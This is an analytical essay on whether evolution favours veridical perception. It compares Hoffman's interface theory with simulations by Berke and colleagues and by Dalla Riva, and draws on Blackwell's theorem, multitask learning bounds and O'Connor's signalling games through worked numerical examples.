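Berke and colleagues say their results are all the more striking because the simulations favoured the interface theory in at least four ways.

The simulations excluded monotonic payoffs, which would have made it easier for veridical strategies to win. This was a concession to interface theorists, though a small one if they are right that such payoffs are rare in nature.

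The simulations also drew payoff functions at random rather than choosing ones that differed as much as possible. This made it harder for veridical strategies to win when there were few functions. But random sampling also spreads the peaks evenly across the scale, which makes the middle cut the best strategy in the long run. If there were many tasks and they all peaked at states 5, 6 or 7, with each peak equally common, separating the middle from the ends would earn 3.82 and the middle cut 2.76. Adding more such tasks would not change this. Payoffs for salt, water or oxygen could well cluster like this if several of an animal's activities need about the same amount. Whether random sampling helps or hurts veridical perception therefore depends on how varied an animal's real tasks are along that dimension, which the simulations cannot determine.

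The other two reasons concern the rarity of veridical strategies. About 99 percent of the starting strategies were non-veridical, but this was probably not much of a handicap. A random population of 1,000 would include about 11 order-preserving agents, and the chance that at least one of them divided the scale five to six is about 86 percent. Any good strategy missing at the start could have appeared by mutation during the 1,500 generations.

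Mutations were also more likely to break the order than to preserve it. Berke and colleagues put the difference at an order of magnitude, even for the children of veridical parents, but for these children it is smaller. Of the eleven possible single flips to an order-preserving strategy, nine break the order and two preserve it. At a rate of 0.001 per colour, mutation changes only about one child in a hundred. It lowers the share of veridical agents in the final population, but it should seldom determine which strategy dominates unless the difference in payoff is slight.

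In a note, Berke and colleagues mention another way the simulations may have favoured interfaces. Every simulated strategy takes the same resources to run, but a perceptual system with a single threshold may be easier to build than one that has to give the same colour to separate parts of the scale. If so, real selection would favour single thresholds somewhat more than the simulations do.

A more serious simplification is that the agents are given the knowledge they need to work out which colour has the higher payoff: the current payoff of every state and the states each colour covers. Every strategy gets this knowledge, so it does not bias the contest directly. But an animal facing a new task would have to learn from experience which colour to prefer, and the simulations don't show which kind of strategy would make that easier.

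### More colours, replications and replies

The simulated agents see only two colours, but Berke and colleagues state in a note that the pattern does not depend on the exact number of colours, states, agents or choices. They give no figures for these variants. The reasoning about boundaries suggests that they are right as long as smooth payoff humps are spread evenly over the scale. With four colours, an agent needs at least three boundaries, and it has only three if each colour covers a single unbroken stretch. Such strategies are rarer than with two colours. Including those that leave some colours unused, they make up 4,084 of about 4.2 million strategies, or roughly one in a thousand.

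As the number of colours grows, however, it becomes easier to pass the test for veridicality without capturing the order of the world. Eleven colours assigned at random, one to each state, would pass because no colour would cover two separate parts of the scale. A simulation with many colours would therefore need a stricter test.

No one seems to have published an exact replication. Dalla Riva's simulations come closest, but they base fitness on how accurately an agent can estimate a state's payoff from its percept, rather than on the payoffs it collects by choosing. He also defines "veridical" differently, as distinguishing every state from every other. No strategy can do that with two percepts and eleven states, so none of the strategies that won in Berke and colleagues' simulations would count as veridical.

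Dalla Riva also ran simulations with eleven percepts, enough to give each state its own. With sharply peaked beta payoffs, only about 1 percent of the final population used a separate percept for each state. With a different set of tasks, in which every pair of states differed clearly in payoff, the figure was about 63 percent. When two states have nearly the same payoff in most tasks, giving them the same percept reduces an agent's payoff so little that selection is too weak to offset mutation. These runs don't contradict the original result, because an agent can merge a few neighbouring states and still preserve order. But they show that many varied tasks need not lead to perception that distinguishes every state, even when the agent has enough percepts to do so.

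Hoffman's group does not appear to have published a reply to the simulations, though there may be a preprint that was missed. *Interfacing consciousness*, a 2024 paper that builds on the interface theory, repeats the argument that payoff functions generally do not preserve the structure of the world. That argument applies to each payoff function separately. Berke and colleagues can accept it, because none of their payoff functions is monotonic and a veridical strategy still wins when there are enough functions.

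Earlier work by the group suggests how it might respond. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* (2013), Hoffman, Singh and Mark defined interface strategies so broadly that veridical ones are a special case, and used "strict interface" for strategies that do not preserve the world's structure. By this definition, the winners in Berke and colleagues' simulations are still interface strategies, as Berke and colleagues acknowledge. The simulations challenge only the claim that strict interfaces generally win.

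Hoffman and colleagues also denied that non-veridical perception must come with rigid behaviour, since a computer desktop supports many tasks. But the desktop still needs separate icons for files that users handle differently in those tasks. If two documents shared one icon, the user could not choose which to delete, however flexible the rest of the system was.

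## What must a perceptual system shared by many tasks preserve?

Two files can share an icon without harm if the user never needs to treat them differently. Dalla Riva develops this idea into a mathematical theory of perceptual systems that serve many tasks. He posted it as a preprint in March 2026 and had not revised it by August.

The theory applies to an organism that uses one perceptual strategy for all its tasks. Its task ecology is the set of those tasks, each weighted by how often it comes up and how much it matters. Dalla Riva argues that selection favours ecological veridicality, which means assigning different percepts to any two world states that some task in the ecology treats differently. The strategy can ignore all other differences.

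### Task distance

In the model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a known probability. On each task, the organism estimates the payoff of the current state from its percept alone. The percept stays the same from task to task, but the readout, which turns the percept into an estimate, can change. Fitness falls steadily as the squared error of the estimates, averaged over states and tasks, rises.

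The task distance between two states is the squared difference between their payoffs, averaged over the task ecology. Suppose the ecology has two equally weighted tasks, and the states pay 3 and 1 on the first and 2 and 2 on the second. The squared differences are 4 and 0, so the task distance is 2. The ecology separates two states if their task distance is above zero, which happens whenever a task with positive weight gives them different payoffs.

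Because the task distance squares the differences in payoff, tasks with opposite preferences don't cancel out the way they would in an average payoff. If one task gives a payoff of 20 for the freshest pool and 0 for the saltiest, and an equally common task does the reverse, the task distance between the two pools is 400.

Two states that both match a third on every task must also match each other, so states can be sorted into groups whose members the ecology does not separate. Ecological veridicality requires states in different groups to have different percepts, but states in the same group may have the same percept or different ones. If the ecology separates every pair of states, each group contains a single state, so an ecologically veridical strategy is also fully discriminating.

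### Why zero error requires every separation

Dalla Riva's main theorem is that the expected error is zero exactly when no separated pair shares a percept. The proof takes four steps.

1. A percept tells the organism only that the state is one of those the percept covers. The best estimate of the payoff is their average payoff, weighted by probability, so the expected squared error is the variance of the payoffs within that set.
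2. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the payoffs in the set are equal.
3. The total error is a weighted average of these variances over percepts and tasks. It can be zero only if every variance with positive weight is zero.
4. So if the error is zero, states that share a percept have the same payoff on every task that counts, which means that no separated pair shares a percept. Conversely, if no separated pair shares a percept, every variance is zero and so is the error.

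It follows that the organism needs at least as many percepts as there are groups of unseparated states.

The error added by merging a separated pair depends on how far apart the two states are. If one percept covers only those two states, with probabilities *a* and *b*, merging them adds *ab*/(*a* + *b*) times their task distance to the error. With eleven equally likely states, that is 1/22 of the distance.

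Dalla Riva notes that the theorem holds for squared error and for any other scoring rule under which only the honest best estimate gets the best expected score. It also applies to agents that choose between options, like those in the 2022 simulations. If two separated states share a percept and appear together as options, the agent can only guess between them, and on some task a wrong guess lowers its payoff.

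However, strategies that make some errors can rank differently on estimation than on choice. This happens with the frog that has only two colours and lays eggs and feeds equally often. Its average squared error is lower with colours tuned to egg-laying (26.1) than with a single cut after the third salinity level (29.9). But when the frog chooses between two pools, the single cut gives a higher payoff, 12.02 against 11.78. Squared error gives more weight to the task with the wider spread of payoffs, which here is egg-laying.

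### Too few percepts

When there are fewer percepts than groups, the organism has to merge some separated states. The expected error is then half the average task distance between two independent draws from the states a percept covers, averaged over the percepts. The best strategy therefore assigns states with small task distances between them to the same percept.

This is the kind of problem the *k*-means algorithm addresses, sorting data points into a fixed number of clusters. Each state is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs on the tasks. With a single task, payoff is the only coordinate, so the best clusters are ranges of payoff, and grouping states this way is an interface strategy.

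With many varied tasks, the clusters can follow the order of the world instead. In the earlier example with nine tasks, each task gave a payoff of 8 at its peak, 6 at the neighbouring states and 0 elsewhere. Away from the ends of the scale, the task distance is 8.9 between neighbouring states, 22.2 between states two steps apart and 30.2 between those three or more steps apart. An agent with two percepts should therefore keep neighbours together. Cutting the scale in the middle leaves an error of 6.39, compared with 6.87 for separating the middle from the ends and 6.91 for cutting after the third state. Without any percepts, the error would be 9.06.

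The clustering theorem explains why Berke and colleagues found interface strategies when there was one payoff function and order-preserving strategies when there were many. The latter preserve order because the tasks give neighbouring states similar payoffs.

Tasks with more weight have more influence on the distances, so an organism with few percepts should use them for the distinctions its most important tasks require. Dalla Riva tested this by making one region of a simulated world up to 100 times as important as another. The evolved strategies used slightly more percepts in the more important region, but the error bars mostly overlapped.

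### Four states and two tasks

An example with four equally likely states shows how these results fit together. Task A has payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 0 for states 1 to 4, and task B has payoffs of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The label 14/23 means the strategy that gives states 1 and 4 one percept and states 2 and 3 another. The table gives the expected error for every strategy that uses two percepts, with the tasks equally weighted.

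| Grouping | Error on task A | Error on task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/23 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 12/34 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 13/24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Any one state alone, the other three together | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The strategy 14/23 is perfect for task A alone. It is also a typical interface strategy, since it merges the two ends of the scale. If task B is added with equal weight, 14/23 ties with the order-preserving 12/34, because each strategy is perfect for one task and useless for the other. If task A has more weight, 14/23 wins.

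A third task can also favour the interface. Suppose task C reverses the payoffs of task A, to 1, 0, 0 and 1, and all three tasks have equal weight. The error is then 0.083 for 14/23 and 0.167 for 12/34, because task C requires exactly the same distinctions as task A.

Each task needs only two percepts on its own, but together the two tasks separate every pair of states. State 1 differs from state 2 on task A, from state 4 on task B, and from state 3 on both. The organism therefore needs four percepts to reach zero error. With three, its lowest possible error is 0.0625, which it reaches by merging one pair of states at a task distance of 0.5.

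The task distances also differ from the distances on the original scale. If we plot each state by its payoffs on the two tasks, the four states form the corners of a square. States 1 and 4 are as close together as states 1 and 2, even though states 1 and 4 are at opposite ends of the original scale. An organism could have zero error on both tasks without representing that scale, so being able to tell the states apart may not be enough for veridical perception.

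### What mutation does to equally good strategies

An organism with four percepts and only task A can use the 14/23 grouping or give each state its own percept, and its error is zero either way. So on this theory, an interface strategy has no accuracy advantage over a fully discriminating one on a single task. Dalla Riva suggests that mutation determines which strategy prevails.

In the four-state example, suppose a mutation moves one state to another percept, chosen at random from the other three. For an organism with the 14/23 strategy, the mutation does harm only if the state joins the opposite group, which happens one time in three. A fully discriminating organism already uses all four percepts, so the moved state must share one with another state. Two of the three other states have a different payoff on task A, so the mutation does harm two times in three. The offspring of interface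 organisms therefore keep a perfect strategy more often, even though their parents had no advantage in payoff.

Selection lowers the population's average error in each generation by an amount proportional to the variance of error among the agents, but mutation can raise the average again. Dalla Riva proves that a very large population eventually settles around the best strategy that mutation can reach, as long as the mutations satisfy certain conditions. This may not be the best strategy overall, because reaching a better one may require passing through strategies that are not viable. In an exact calculation with four states and no random sampling, at least 93 percent of the population became ecologically veridical whenever there were enough percepts.

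### Eleven states and eleven percepts

Larger simulations gave less uniform results. Dalla Riva ran populations of 500 agents for 5,000 generations, with eleven states and enough percepts for each state to have its own. He used six families of tasks and ran 30 simulations for each condition.

In four of the families, each state has a set of abstract features and each task is a random weighting of those features. In the even family, the weights vary equally in all directions. In the other three, their variance is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as large in one direction as in another. The last two families use beta-shaped payoffs like those in the 2022 simulations. The table gives the smallest task distance between any two states in each family and the share of agents that ended up fully discriminating.

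| Task family | Smallest task distance | Fully discriminating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Even in all directions | 1.0 | 63% |
| Uneven by a factor of 10 | 0.22 | 17% |
| Broad beta payoffs | 0.049 | near zero |
| Uneven by a factor of 100 | 0.026 | near zero |
| Sharply peaked beta payoffs | 0.009 | about 1% |
| Uneven by a factor of 1,000 | 0.003 | near zero |

If agents assigned percepts at random, only about one strategy in 7,000 would be fully discriminating, so even 1 percent is far above chance. But full discrimination is the only way to reach zero error in all six families, because every family separates all the states. The theorem is correct about which strategy is best, yet most of the populations did not reach it.

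The reason is that selection can't offset mutation when merging two states lowers fitness very little. A fully discriminating agent uses all eleven percepts, so any single mutation makes two states share a percept. Dalla Riva estimates that, with his settings, selection can maintain a distinction against mutation only if the task distance is above about 0.48.

This threshold is roughly where the proportion of children with a new merger equals the fitness disadvantage of having one. The change near the threshold is gradual. If every pair of states has the same task distance *d*, a standard approximation from population genetics gives the share of agents without a merger as about *e*^(−0.48/*d*). For the even family, where distances are all close to 1, this is 62 percent, almost exactly the share in the simulations. If every pair were only 0.22 apart, it would be 11 percent, which helps explain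 why the family with a smallest distance of 0.22 reached 17 percent despite being below the threshold. Dalla Riva counts this family as above the threshold in one place and below it in another.

The threshold depends on the mutation rate and how strongly errors affect reproduction. A real species could therefore maintain much finer or coarser distinctions than these agents did.

### Low error is poor evidence of veridicality

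In these simulations, the populations with the most veridical agents had the highest average error, though one might expect them to have the lowest. These were the populations in the even family, where most agents were fully discriminating. The average error was low in every family, between about 0.01 and 0.05.

The even family's average error is higher because a merger greatly increases the error of the minority of agents that have one. If the eleven states are equally likely, merging two states at a task distance of 1, as in the even family, adds about 0.045 to the error. Merging the closest pair in the sharply peaked family adds about 0.0004, roughly a hundredth as much.

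Good performance on an organism's usual tasks is therefore weak evidence of how finely it perceives the world. The organism may perform well because it distinguishes all the states, or because the states it confuses hardly ever require different actions. A better test would use tasks in which payoffs differ greatly between the states it might be confusing.

### Why the number of tasks seems to matter in one study but not the other

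In Berke and colleagues' simulations, more payoff functions made veridical strategies much more common. In Dalla Riva's, the number of tasks per generation had little effect on the share of fully discriminating agents within any family. The two studies define veridicality differently, but they seem to conflict mainly because they count tasks differently.

Dalla Riva redraws the tasks in every generation, so a lineage meets 5,000 tasks over a full run even when each generation has only one. Raising the number of tasks per generation does not change the ecology.

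Berke and colleagues instead draw payoff functions from a limited pool. Their description implies that the pool stays the same for a whole run, though they do not say so. If so, a lineage with a pool of five meets the same five functions repeatedly, and its strategy can specialise in them. Changing the size of the pool therefore also changes the environment in which the lineage evolves.

Dalla Riva gives a different explanation. He proves that adding tasks can never reduce the number of groups of states that an organism needs to tell apart, since a pair that one task separates stays separated. He attributes the 2022 pattern to a gradual rise in this number. But a single randomly drawn beta payoff almost certainly gives all eleven states different values, because an exact tie would require a coincidence in the shape of the curve. The number of groups is therefore already at its maximum with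 one task. As the pool grows, the pattern of task distances changes, and with two percepts that pattern determines which states an agent should merge.

### Information that is useful for every decision

An older theorem, from the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), shows when one source of information is at least as useful to a decision-maker as another, whatever the task. This holds exactly when the second source is equivalent to the first with random noise added.

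If adding noise to one source of information turns it into a second, someone with the first source is never at a disadvantage, because they could add the noise themselves and act as if they had the second. The converse is less obvious. If no amount of added noise turns the first source into the second, there is some decision for which the second is more useful. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended an equivalence between two ways of comparing sources to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes.

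One deterministic perceptual strategy is at least as good as another for every task exactly when it distinguishes every pair of states that the other distinguishes. A strategy that distinguishes all states therefore does at least as well as any other on every task, provided that its information takes no extra resources to obtain and the organism makes the best use of it. This fits the 2010 games, where the agent that perceived exact quantities beat the others until the experimenters reduced its payoff for using information.

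The theorem does not rank two strategies when each draws a distinction that the other misses. In the four-state example, 12/34 is better for task B and 14/23 is better for task A, so neither is better for every task. Eleven states can be divided between two percepts in 1,023 ways, and no division, including the one that cuts the scale in the middle, is better than another for every task.

Dalla Riva's theorem can be seen as a restricted version of this comparison. An organism only needs a strategy that loses nothing on the tasks in its ecology, not one that is best for every conceivable decision. An ecologically veridical strategy meets that requirement, and it can use far fewer percepts than there are states if many states don't need to be told apart for those tasks.

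### Learning one representation from many tasks

Machine-learning researchers had already studied how a learner can benefit from sharing a representation between tasks, and Dalla Riva says he adapted the idea from them. The main difference is that their learners have to find a good representation from a limited number of examples.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter 2011, first published in 2000) considers a learner whose tasks are drawn from an environment of related tasks. In recognising handwritten characters, for example, "is this an A?" and "is this a B?" are separate tasks. Straightening and centring each image helps with all of them, so the learner can find this step once and reuse it.

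Baxter showed that the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than *a* + *b*/*T*, where *T* is the number of tasks. Here *a* reflects the examples a learner would need if it already knew the right features, and *b* reflects how many possible sets of features it has to search. If, for example, *a* were 100 and *b* were 10,000, a single task would take 10,100 examples, but 100 tasks would take only 200 each, because the examples needed to find the features would be divided among all the tasks.

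Features that suit enough training tasks will probably also suit new tasks from the same environment. Baxter describes an earlier experiment in which a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully on 2,600 new ones. He also warns that what a system learns from a single task is likely to be specific to that task, like an interface tuned to one payoff function.

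Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, obtained sharper bounds for learners with the same structure as the agents in this debate. Every task shares a representation, and each task has its own predictor, which plays the part of the readout. They compared the learner's error with the lowest that any available representation and predictors could achieve. With *T* tasks and *n* examples of each, the bound on the extra error typically has these parts:

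| Source of extra error | On the training tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the shared representation | shrinks as 1/√(*nT*) | shrinks as 1/√*T* |
| Learning the predictor for each task | shrinks as 1/√*n* | shrinks as 1/√*n* |

Another term, which accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, shrinks at the same rate as the term in the first row. With enough tasks, the term for learning the representation disappears, but the learner still needs examples of each task to learn how to use the representation.

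The right-hand column is the closer parallel to the evolutionary simulations. More examples of the same few tasks do not reduce the part of the bound that comes from learning the representation, so the learner needs more tasks. Similarly, thousands of exposures to the same five payoff functions give a lineage a lot of information about those five but little about the range they came from.

These results are worst-case guarantees, so they give little indication of how many tasks a learner or a species needs in practice. Baxter's general theorem requires at least 130,000 tasks to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the error on new tasks is within 0.1 of the error on the training sample. Dalla Riva gives a comparable bound on the number of tasks needed to expose every strategy that merges separated states. For eleven equally likely states at task distances of at least 1, with payoffs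 between −1 and 1, this bound is about 215,000 tasks. He presents it as proof that the number of tasks needed does not grow exponentially with the number of states, and cautions against using it as an estimate.

The learning results also don't require a shared representation to capture everything about the world. Straightening each character helps the learner because it discards the tilt, which doesn't affect which letter it is. If a later task were to tell whether someone had scanned the page crooked, the learner would need to know the tilt.

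## Does telling states apart amount to representing how the world is ordered?

Dalla Riva's theorems depend only on which states share a percept. Dalla Riva proves that renaming the percepts leaves the error unchanged, so a fully discriminating strategy has zero error even if its percepts scramble the order of the states.

The scrambling matters only if the percepts have some order of their own. Suppose the frog sees salinity as a shade of grey and expects what it learns about one shade to be roughly true of neighbouring shades. Its code is ordered if the shade gets steadily darker, or steadily paler, as the water gets saltier.

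### Scrambled codes

This example has five levels of salinity and two tasks. The table shows two ways of assigning five shades, from 1 (palest) to 5 (darkest), to the salinity levels. The ordered code assigns shades in order of salinity. The value code assigns them in order of the payoff for egg-laying, so a darker pool is always better for eggs.

| Salinity level | Egg-laying payoff | Feeding payoff | Shade in ordered code | Shade in value code |
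|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (freshest) | 2 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 (saltiest) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Both codes distinguish every state, but in the value code the freshest and saltiest pools look nearly the same, while levels 1 and 2 are two shades apart.

If the readout can be anything, the value code does no harm. A hungry frog can prefer the shades in the order 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 and so pick the freshest pool every time. Only two of the 120 ways to assign five shades to five levels follow the order of salinity, but on every possible task all 120 yield the same payoff, so selection on payoff alone does not favor the ordered ones. Dalla Riva's simulations could not have shown whether order evolves, even in the populations where most agents were fully discriminating, because the percepts are unordered labels.

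Telling every state apart does not require many goals either. The egg payoffs in the table have no ties, so a frog that only laid eggs, and whose perception followed the egg payoff exactly, would tell all five levels apart. Its perception would be veridical by Dalla Riva's strictest definition, even though it ranked the levels by their value for eggs.

The two sides disagree about how common such payoff functions are. Dalla Riva shows that a payoff function drawn from a continuous range almost never has ties. In *Probing the interface theory of perception*, their reply to commentaries, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) call one-to-one fitness functions a vanishingly small subset of all possible fitness functions. The answer depends on how finely payoffs are graded. With eleven states, about one function in 7,000 has no ties if there are eleven possible payoff values, but about 95 percent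 have none if there are 1,000. If the world varies continuously, a smooth payoff with a single hump must have ties, because it passes through the same values on the way up and down.

### Few percepts and smooth payoffs

An agent with fewer percepts than there are states of the world has to merge the states whose payoffs are most alike. This can favour percepts that reflect the world's order, but the merged states form unbroken stretches of the scale only if neighbouring states also have similar payoffs.

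Berke and colleagues call this a key assumption of their simulations and of the earlier ones by interface theorists. They write that if payoffs were random and unrelated to a state's position, perceiving the dimension would be useless, and the population would end up spread evenly over all possible strategies. They expect the same result with many tasks whose payoffs are "jumpy", for example rising and falling steeply many times along the scale.

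Berke and colleagues did not simulate these cases, but Dalla Riva's formula for the error gives a partial check. Suppose there are so many unrelated random tasks that every pair of the eleven states is the same task distance, *d*, apart. An agent that estimates payoffs from two percepts then has an error of 9*d*/22, whether it cuts the scale in the middle, alternates the colours, separates one state from the other ten or divides the states in any other way. Preserving the order therefore gives no advantage, as Berke and colleagues predict.

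The prediction fails when there is a single payoff that jumps up and down along the scale. If payoffs alternate between 10 and 0, for example, an agent that sees odd-numbered states as green and even-numbered ones as red will get a 10 whenever one is available. Selection would strongly favour this strategy, which ignores the order of the states. The same is true with many tasks if their payoffs all rise and fall together.

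Berke and colleagues conclude that the assumption must hold for any perceptual system, since there would otherwise be no reason to perceive the dimension. This shows that the dimension must be connected to payoffs in some way, but the connection need not be smooth. For example, a crab might feed at low tide, which comes about every twelve and a half hours. Plotted against hours elapsed, its payoff is a wave with many peaks. The crab still benefits from perceiving where it is in the tidal cycle, and it will then have the same percept at times days apart.

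One could fairly answer that the crab perceives the tide, not the time, and that its payoffs vary smoothly with the tide. But this answer uses the payoffs to pick out the dimension that the crab perceives, which concedes a good deal to the interface theory. The safer conclusion, which Berke and colleagues also state, is that their result covers only dimensions along which nearby states have similar payoffs.

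### Similar states and similar acts

In *Evolving Perceptual Categories* (2014), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor examined a model whose results depend entirely on this assumption. The model uses "sim-max" games, which Gerhard Jäger introduced in 2007 to study signalling. Like Martínez, O'Connor treats the sender and receiver as parts of a single organism. Each of the receiver's acts suits one state perfectly, and the payoff falls as the distance between that state and the actual one grows.

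Suppose there are eleven states, a matching act for each, and a payoff of 10 minus the distance between state and act. The organism has two signals. If it uses one signal for states 1 to 5 and the other for states 6 to 11, and responds with acts 3 and 8, it earns 8.64 on average. If it uses one signal for the middle states, 4 to 8, and the other for both ends, it earns at most 7.27, the same as it would earn with no signals by always choosing act 6. The second scheme doesn't help because one signal covers both low and high states, which call for opposite acts.

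This organism has only one goal, but its response is graded, such as how far to leap, whereas the egg-laying frog can only accept or reject a pool. Each act has its own payoff function, a hump centred on the state that the act suits best. An animal with one goal and many possible acts is therefore in much the same position as an animal with many goals, and both can benefit from representing order. The reply from flexibility may therefore apply to more animals than its supporters claim.

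In the best strategies for these games, each signal covers an unbroken region of states. Jäger showed that the stable strategies have this form under a standard model of selection. Elliott Wagner later found that populations can also stay near strategies without this form, though O'Connor reports that this is less likely when there are many states.

O'Connor points out that the model does not support the conclusion that evolved categories follow the real similarities between things. The distance between two states in a sim-max game only describes how the same acts pay off in both. If someone shuffled the names of the states but kept the payoffs attached, the same groups would evolve, though their members would now be scattered over the scale. The model shows only that organisms will group together states that call for the same act.

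O'Connor gives a mixed answer about how closely those groups match the world. A vervet monkey should respond the same way to a leopard 20 feet away as to one 21 feet away, so very similar situations will usually fall into the same group. But very different situations can share a group too. If the same escape works against leopards and human hunters, the monkey has no need to tell them apart. Similarly, in colour vision, surfaces that reflect light in nearly identical ways look alike, but so do some that reflect it quite differently.

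O'Connor therefore rejects both the textbook view and Hoffman's. Hoffman's view needs the further assumption that payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world, which she considers unwarranted. The theorem that randomly chosen payoff functions rarely preserve order does not establish this assumption, because her argument only needs payoffs to be smooth, which is a much weaker condition. With eleven states and eleven payoff values, about two in a million functions preserve order, but about 2 percent never change more sharply between neighbouring states than the frog's original egg payoffs do. The share of smooth payoff functions is probably far higher than 2 percent for real animals, because payoffs in nearby states are not independent draws. For example, a leopard 20 feet away can do almost the same things as one 21 feet away, so the payoffs at those distances are related.

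### Easier readouts and new tasks

Order might also be useful because it makes percepts easier to use. A hungry frog with the ordered code in the table needs only one rule, to prefer paler pools, while with the value code it has to remember a separate ranking of five shades. For egg-laying the advantage is reversed, because the value code needs only the rule "darker is better" and the ordered code needs a preference for the middle. For a frog with only one task, percepts arranged by value would be easiest to use.

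The ordered code does better when the frog has both tasks. Suppose the frog sometimes mistakes a shade for one next to it in the code. In the ordered code, neighbouring shades differ in payoff by 5 on average for feeding and 9.5 for egg-laying. In the value code, they differ by 12.5 and 5. If the tasks are equally common, the mean difference is 7.25 for the ordered code and 8.75 for the value code, and no arrangement of the five shades has a lower mean than the ordered one.

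The difference is larger when a task is new. Suppose the frog has never fed before. It tries the palest, the middle and the darkest shade, then judges each of the others by the tried shades on either side of it.

- With the ordered code, it finds payoffs of 20, 10 and 0. It expects 15 and 5 from the two shades it has not tried, and both guesses are right.
- With the value code, the three shades it tries are levels 5, 4 and 3, which pay 0, 5 and 10. It expects 2.5 from shade 2, but this is the freshest pool and pays 20.

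The second frog would avoid the best pool available. It could correct this mistake by trying every shade, but that would take a long time if there were many more levels.

Berke and colleagues stress that people readily take up goals that no ancestor had, such as using a tree branch to replace the leg of a standing desk. This ability may be the best reason to expect ordered percepts. But neither their agents nor Dalla Riva's have to learn a readout, and no other simulation in this debate seems to require it, so the case for selection for ordered percepts still rests on small examples like the frog's. A direct test would give agents a long series of new tasks, allow only a few trials on each, and let the arrangement of their percepts evolve.

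Such a test would probably produce ordered percepts if the new tasks were smooth along the same scale as the old ones. There is no general guarantee that they will be, and if they were not, an ordered code would mislead the frog as badly as the value code does here. O'Connor (2019), in *Games and Kinds*, questions a related assumption about natural kinds, that things sharing a cluster of properties straightforwardly support successful generalisation.

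### Similarity between percepts

The psychologist Roger Shepard made generalisation central to the study of perception. He proposed that an animal that has enjoyed one apple assumes there is a region of similar things with the same consequences, and judges a second apple by whether it is likely to fall inside that region. Shepard and Chipman (1970) also described how perception could be accurate even if no percept resembles its object, because the relations between percepts can match the relations between the objects. They called this match second-order isomorphism.

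Shimon Edelman, a psychologist at Cornell University, used this idea to answer the interface theory in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots* (2014). He agrees with Hoffman and colleagues that it makes no sense for a percept to resemble a car or a molecule. But a perceiver can still be right that two ripe bananas are more alike than a ripe one and an unripe one. By this standard, a perceptual system is truthful if it ranks similarities in the same order as the world does. The ordered code in the table largely meets this standard, but the value code fails because it places the two most different pools next to each other.

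Edelman argues that any smooth perceptual channel will preserve similarity over short distances. A channel is smooth if small changes in the stimulus produce small changes in the percept. He does not expect the match to hold between very different things, such as orange and blue, which lie on opposite sides of the colour circle. He conjectures that evolution tends to supply smooth channels. A new sense probably starts out so insensitive that everything feels much the same, and selection then sharpens it until small differences register.

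A smooth channel can still be an interface. Suppose the shade the frog sees darkens and pales as a bell-shaped egg payoff rises and falls. The channel is smooth, and the shades keep the order of salinity within the fresh pools and within the salty pools. But a very fresh pool and a very salty one look identical. A channel can therefore give similar shades to pools of similar salinity and still merge very different pools, as interface theorists predict.

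The local claim also needs qualifying when the world varies in more than one way. A smooth channel may be far more sensitive to salt than to temperature. Two pools with a slight difference in salt could then look less alike than two with a larger difference in temperature, however small both differences are.

Hoffman and colleagues replied that no conjecture was needed, because smooth channels had competed with fitness-tuned ones in hundreds of thousands of simulations and generally went extinct. But the evolving foragers they had described saw only red and green. A strategy with two colours has to jump between them at some point, so such contests compare ordered categories with unordered ones and provide little evidence about smooth channels.

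Their answer to Shepard is stronger. They agree that animals generalise smoothly from one percept to similar ones, but explain this by payoffs. In their example, one colour represents both the smallest and the largest quantities of a resource, which are the worst, and the most similar colour represents quantities that are slightly better. Similar percepts therefore have similar payoffs, even though they may represent very different quantities. For an animal with one goal, this explains smooth generalisation just as well as Shepard's account does.

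The explanation is incomplete when there are several goals, because two states can have similar consequences for one goal and opposite consequences for another, as the freshest and saltiest pools do for egg-laying and feeding. Hoffman and colleagues would need to say which consequences should determine how similar two percepts are.

### The order of the world or the order of the payoffs?

Task distance averages over all the tasks, but it does not always recover the order of the world. In the four-state example from the previous section, the two tasks place the states on a ring, with state 1 as close to state 4 as it is to state 2. States that are neighbours in the world remain neighbours, but the states at the two ends of the line become neighbours too. Human colour vision similarly maps the line of visible wavelengths onto a circle of hues, in which violet looks closer to red, at the other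 end of the spectrum, than to green.

Adding a third task can turn the ring back into a line. Suppose the third task pays 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four states, and all three tasks have equal weight. The task distance is then 0.67 between neighbours, 2 between states two steps apart and 3.33 between the two ends. The ends are now farthest apart because the third task's payoffs for them are so different. An animal whose percepts followed these distances would represent the states in their true order.

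Many varied tasks do not guarantee this. In the earlier example with nine tasks, whose payoffs peak at states 2 to 10, state 1 is at a task distance of 4.4 from state 2, 11.1 from state 3 and only 8 from state 11. The two ends of the scale are close because both are worthless for nearly every task. This may be another reason the most common mistake in the simulations by Berke and colleagues was to give one end of the scale the colour of the other.

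Task distance reflects the order of the world most clearly in a special case that Dalla Riva works out. Each state has a set of measurable features, and its payoff in each task is the sum of those features, multiplied by random weights specific to that task. Task distance then depends only on how much two states differ in their features, and a feature counts for more if its weight varies more from task to task. Suppose the weights average zero and are independent, with a variance of 100 for salt and 1 for temperature. Two pools one unit apart in salt then have a task distance of 100, while two pools five units apart in temperature have a task distance of only 25. Task distance therefore reflects real differences between states, but the tasks determine how much each difference matters. This case also assumes that payoffs rise or fall steadily with every feature, which interface theorists think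 is rare.

In another commentary on the interface theory, the psychologist Barton Anderson pointed out that many scales of human perception rise steadily with physical quantities, including those in the sensory laws that began experimental psychology. Hoffman and colleagues answer that physical measurements are themselves an extension of the human interface, so these laws relate two descriptions within the interface rather than linking perception to an independent world. This reply makes their theory compatible with the evidence, but only because no measured scale could then count against it. The evidence still bears on the narrower question about selection, because steady scales should be rare if perception generally ranked things by their value for a single goal, and they are common.

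## Does a changing environment select for the same thing as changing goals?

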